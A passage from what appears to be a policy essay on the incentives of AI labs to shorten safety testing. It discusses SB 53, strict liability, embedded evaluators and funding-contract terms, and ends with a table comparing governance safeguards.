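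SB 53 has only a weak effect of this kind, because it requires labs to describe their tests but not to test for longer. It mostly keeps a candid lab from being the only one to publish its risks. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law was probably less of a burden for it than for some of its competitors.

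Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, makes a broader case for common rules in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He compares companies to footballers in a badly refereed match, where even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. He thinks big investment funds make this worse by pressing managers for immediate returns. Shareholders in companies that sold tobacco, asbestos and opioids often kept their profits even though the companies never fully paid for the damage.

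Strine would initially hold companies strictly liable when their AI harms people, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. If the company couldn't pay, its owners would have to, including individual investors if necessary. Funders would then have a direct reason to ask for more testing.

In the earlier example, the lab with a $5 billion instalment at stake would skip a test unless the test had at least a 15% chance of averting $2 billion of harm. If the lab had to pay for all of the harm instead of a fifth, that threshold would fall to 3%. Society starts to gain from the test at 0.5%, but liability alone wouldn't lower the threshold that far because the lab would still fear losing the instalment. The threshold would fall to 0.5% if investors also stopped punishing the delay because every lab had to run the test.

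Strict liability could frighten investors away from useful products, and no lab could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. Any rule is also weaker if a company can escape it by moving. Strine warns that small tax havens might offer AI companies protection from liability in exchange for fees. The EU AI Act covers many countries, but he thinks the EU, the United States and other wealthy democracies may have to cooperate to control companies that are richer than many nations.

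### Evaluators and voluntary promises

Labs can accept outside checks before any law requires them. Anthropic, for example, has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for another organisation. An evaluator with access to both versions of a test plan could notice if the lab cut it from seven weeks to three just after a fundraising meeting.

What an embedded evaluator can do with its findings depends on its contract with the lab. The lab could restrict what the evaluator discloses, as OpenAI did with Epoch AI over FrontierMath, or end the contract after an unfavorable finding. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one lab is also exposed to pressure from its funder.

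A better contract would run for several years, let the evaluator report serious concerns to a regulator, and pay the evaluator from a fund that all the labs contribute to. SB 53 doesn't go this far. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches outside assessment, but doesn't guarantee assessors any particular access.

The September 2026 accord between the White House and leading AI companies is voluntary, like OpenAI's 2023 promise on testing. Breaking a public promise to run a test can embarrass a company, but the company may prefer that to a late launch. Voluntary measures are most useful as trials of what a later law could require, since labs can find out which kinds of access help evaluators before legislators settle the details.

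### What funders can put in their contracts

Funders can remove some of the pressure themselves. The known conditions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding concern matters such as restructuring, revenue, leases and equipment, and none of them makes a payment depend on safety evidence.

A condition that ties funding to safety tests would need careful wording. If an investor paid $5 billion only when a model passed its tests, the lab would have a strong reason to choose easy ones. It would be safer to pay once the lab had completed an agreed set of tests and given the full results, good or bad, to an outside evaluator. Finding a problem would then not put the payment at risk. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the lab hadn't changed the agreed tests.

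Contracts should also avoid launch dates. If investors need a deadline, the contract could move it back by one day for every day the safety team requests. An outside evaluator could review any extension beyond 60 days to stop managers from passing off ordinary delays as caution. NASA's managers might have worried less about the date for Node 2 if a similar rule had let it move.

Longer funding commitments help because a lab has to impress its funders less often. An investor could promise three years of funding in fixed quarterly payments and keep the right to stop them for fraud or misuse of the money. The drawback is that the investor might keep funding work that has plainly failed, as American agencies did with machine translation. A review every 18 months would limit the waste if reviewers examined the quality of the work as well as the number of launches.

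Some of the legal tools already exist. Weiss notes that start-up investors routinely sign contracts giving up the right to sue directors over certain decisions, and that courts have upheld such terms. The terms must be narrow and can't protect directors who deliberately break their duties. Delaware law also expressly allows a company to agree by contract to get a shareholder's consent before taking certain actions. A lab could use such a contract to give a safety body with a token share a veto over releases, though Weiss warns that other shareholders might challenge it.

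Unilever accepted limits on its control over Ben & Jerry's in their deal, then got round them with the powers it had kept. An investor that gives up control over launch dates but can still refuse the next instalment of funding for any reason has kept most of its influence.

| Safeguard | Pressure it blocks | Who can weaken or remove it | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's control | Investors' votes and orders to release a model | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | Officials saved it in 2025; no known case of a blocked release |
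| Anthropic's Trust | Investors' choice of most directors | Founders and employees together | No public conflict so far |
| Profit caps | The hope of unlimited gains | The company and its investors | No, OpenAI dropped them in 2025 |
| Separate release authority and training checkpoints | Sales targets and launch dates | The lab's leaders | Little public evidence |
| Reserved computing power | Diversion of chips to products | The lab's leaders | Reportedly not at OpenAI |
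| SB 53 | Quietly breaking published safety rules | California's lawmakers; each lab can rewrite its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Secret changes to tests | The lab, unless a contract or law prevents it | Too new to judge |
| Safety terms in funding contracts | Fear of losing an instalment | The lab and its funder together | No known example |
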